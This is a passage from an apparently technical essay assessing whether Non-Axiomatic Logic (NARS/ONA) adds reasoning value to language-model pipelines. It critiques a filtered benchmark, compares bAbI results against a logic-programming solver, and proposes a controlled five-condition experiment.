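Gabriel and Wang deal with such problems by keeping an example only if ONA's label matches the known answer. Every reference program therefore works, but ONA also gets every example right by construction. The benchmark can measure how well a model translates, but it can't test whether NARS reasons better than another engine.

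The filter also removes cases in which NARS and classical logic give different answers. Suppose all clock tests are flaky and the date test is flaky. NARS can guess by abduction that the date test is a clock test, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence below 0.5. The labelling rule uses only frequency, so it would label this guess "true". The classical label is "uncertain", so the filter would discard the example. Confidence still affects which answer ONA selects, but the label doesn't distinguish a well-supported conclusion from a guess.

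The only trained baseline so far is a version of Phi-2, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters. According to its model card, *Phi-2 LoRA Adapter*, it reads the English problem and picks one of the three labels. It never writes Narsese, so it doesn't test the pipeline. Gabriel and Wang describe its behaviour as encouraging but give no accuracy figures. They also propose rewarding a model during training when its translation leads ONA to the right answer, but they haven't tried this yet.

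### Whether NAL makes the difference

The clearest published gain from adding logic to a language model comes from a system that doesn't use NAL. *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* (2023) used GPT-3 to translate bAbI questions into facts, then found the answers with a solver for answer set programming, a form of logic programming.

| Method | Accuracy on bAbI |
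|---|---|
| GPT-3 with a few examples | 80.34% |
| GPT-3 with examples that spell out the reasoning | 86.18% |
| GPT-3 with the solver | 99.99% |

The system received a knowledge module for each data set, so part of the gain may come from knowledge people supplied. Current models would also start from a much higher baseline. But the improvement can't be credited to NAL specifically, because an ordinary solver provides it as well. Hammer (2015), in *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) solving the Facebook AI Research bAbI tasks*, had applied NARS alone to all 20 kinds of question, so a system can reach the answers with either logic.

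Other programs can do most of the jobs that the combined systems give to NAL. *OntoAct* (2026) surveys agents that use knowledge graphs as memory, solvers to decide what follows from a translation, and critics to check plans. One of them, WALL-E, compares a language model's predictions with what happened, learns rules from the mismatches, and uses them to block actions. A test suite or proof assistant often checks the coding agent's work more strictly than NAL does, because it checks the patch and not just the argument for it.

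NAL should have an advantage when evidence is incomplete, contradictory and spread over several beliefs. Suppose the agent's records show that nine out of ten clock tests were flaky, but according to one report clock tests are never flaky. The agent has to judge whether a date test that probably reads the clock is flaky too. An ordinary solver needs additional rules to handle the contradiction, while a table of counts can handle it but can't apply the result to the date test. NAL does both, and it also tracks whether two beliefs are based on the same observation.

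An experiment could isolate this advantage by giving one language model the same translated evidence and the same amount of computation in each of five conditions:

- plain-text notes
- a store that counts observations and records their sources, without drawing inferences
- the same store with an ordinary solver
- the same store with a probabilistic reasoner, such as PLN
- the same store with NAL

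If NAL only matched the second condition, the benefit would come from keeping good records. If it beat the solver but not PLN, the benefit would come from reasoning with degrees of support, not from NAL's particular formulas. The experimenters should repeat the test with translations that people have corrected, because translation errors can hide the difference between two reasoners. They should also score the systems' probabilities, since accuracy alone doesn't penalise overconfidence.

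On questions that need only a count of independent observations, NAL should tie with the counting store, because ONA's expectation is then the same as the KT code's estimate. The comparison is informative on questions that require several inferences from evidence of unequal quality. An easier test, using the existing NARS-GPT, would be to give every belief the same confidence, both when ONA reasons and when GPT-4 writes the answer, and count how many answers get worse. If hardly any do, the system is benefiting from its memory and not from NAL's measure of evidence.
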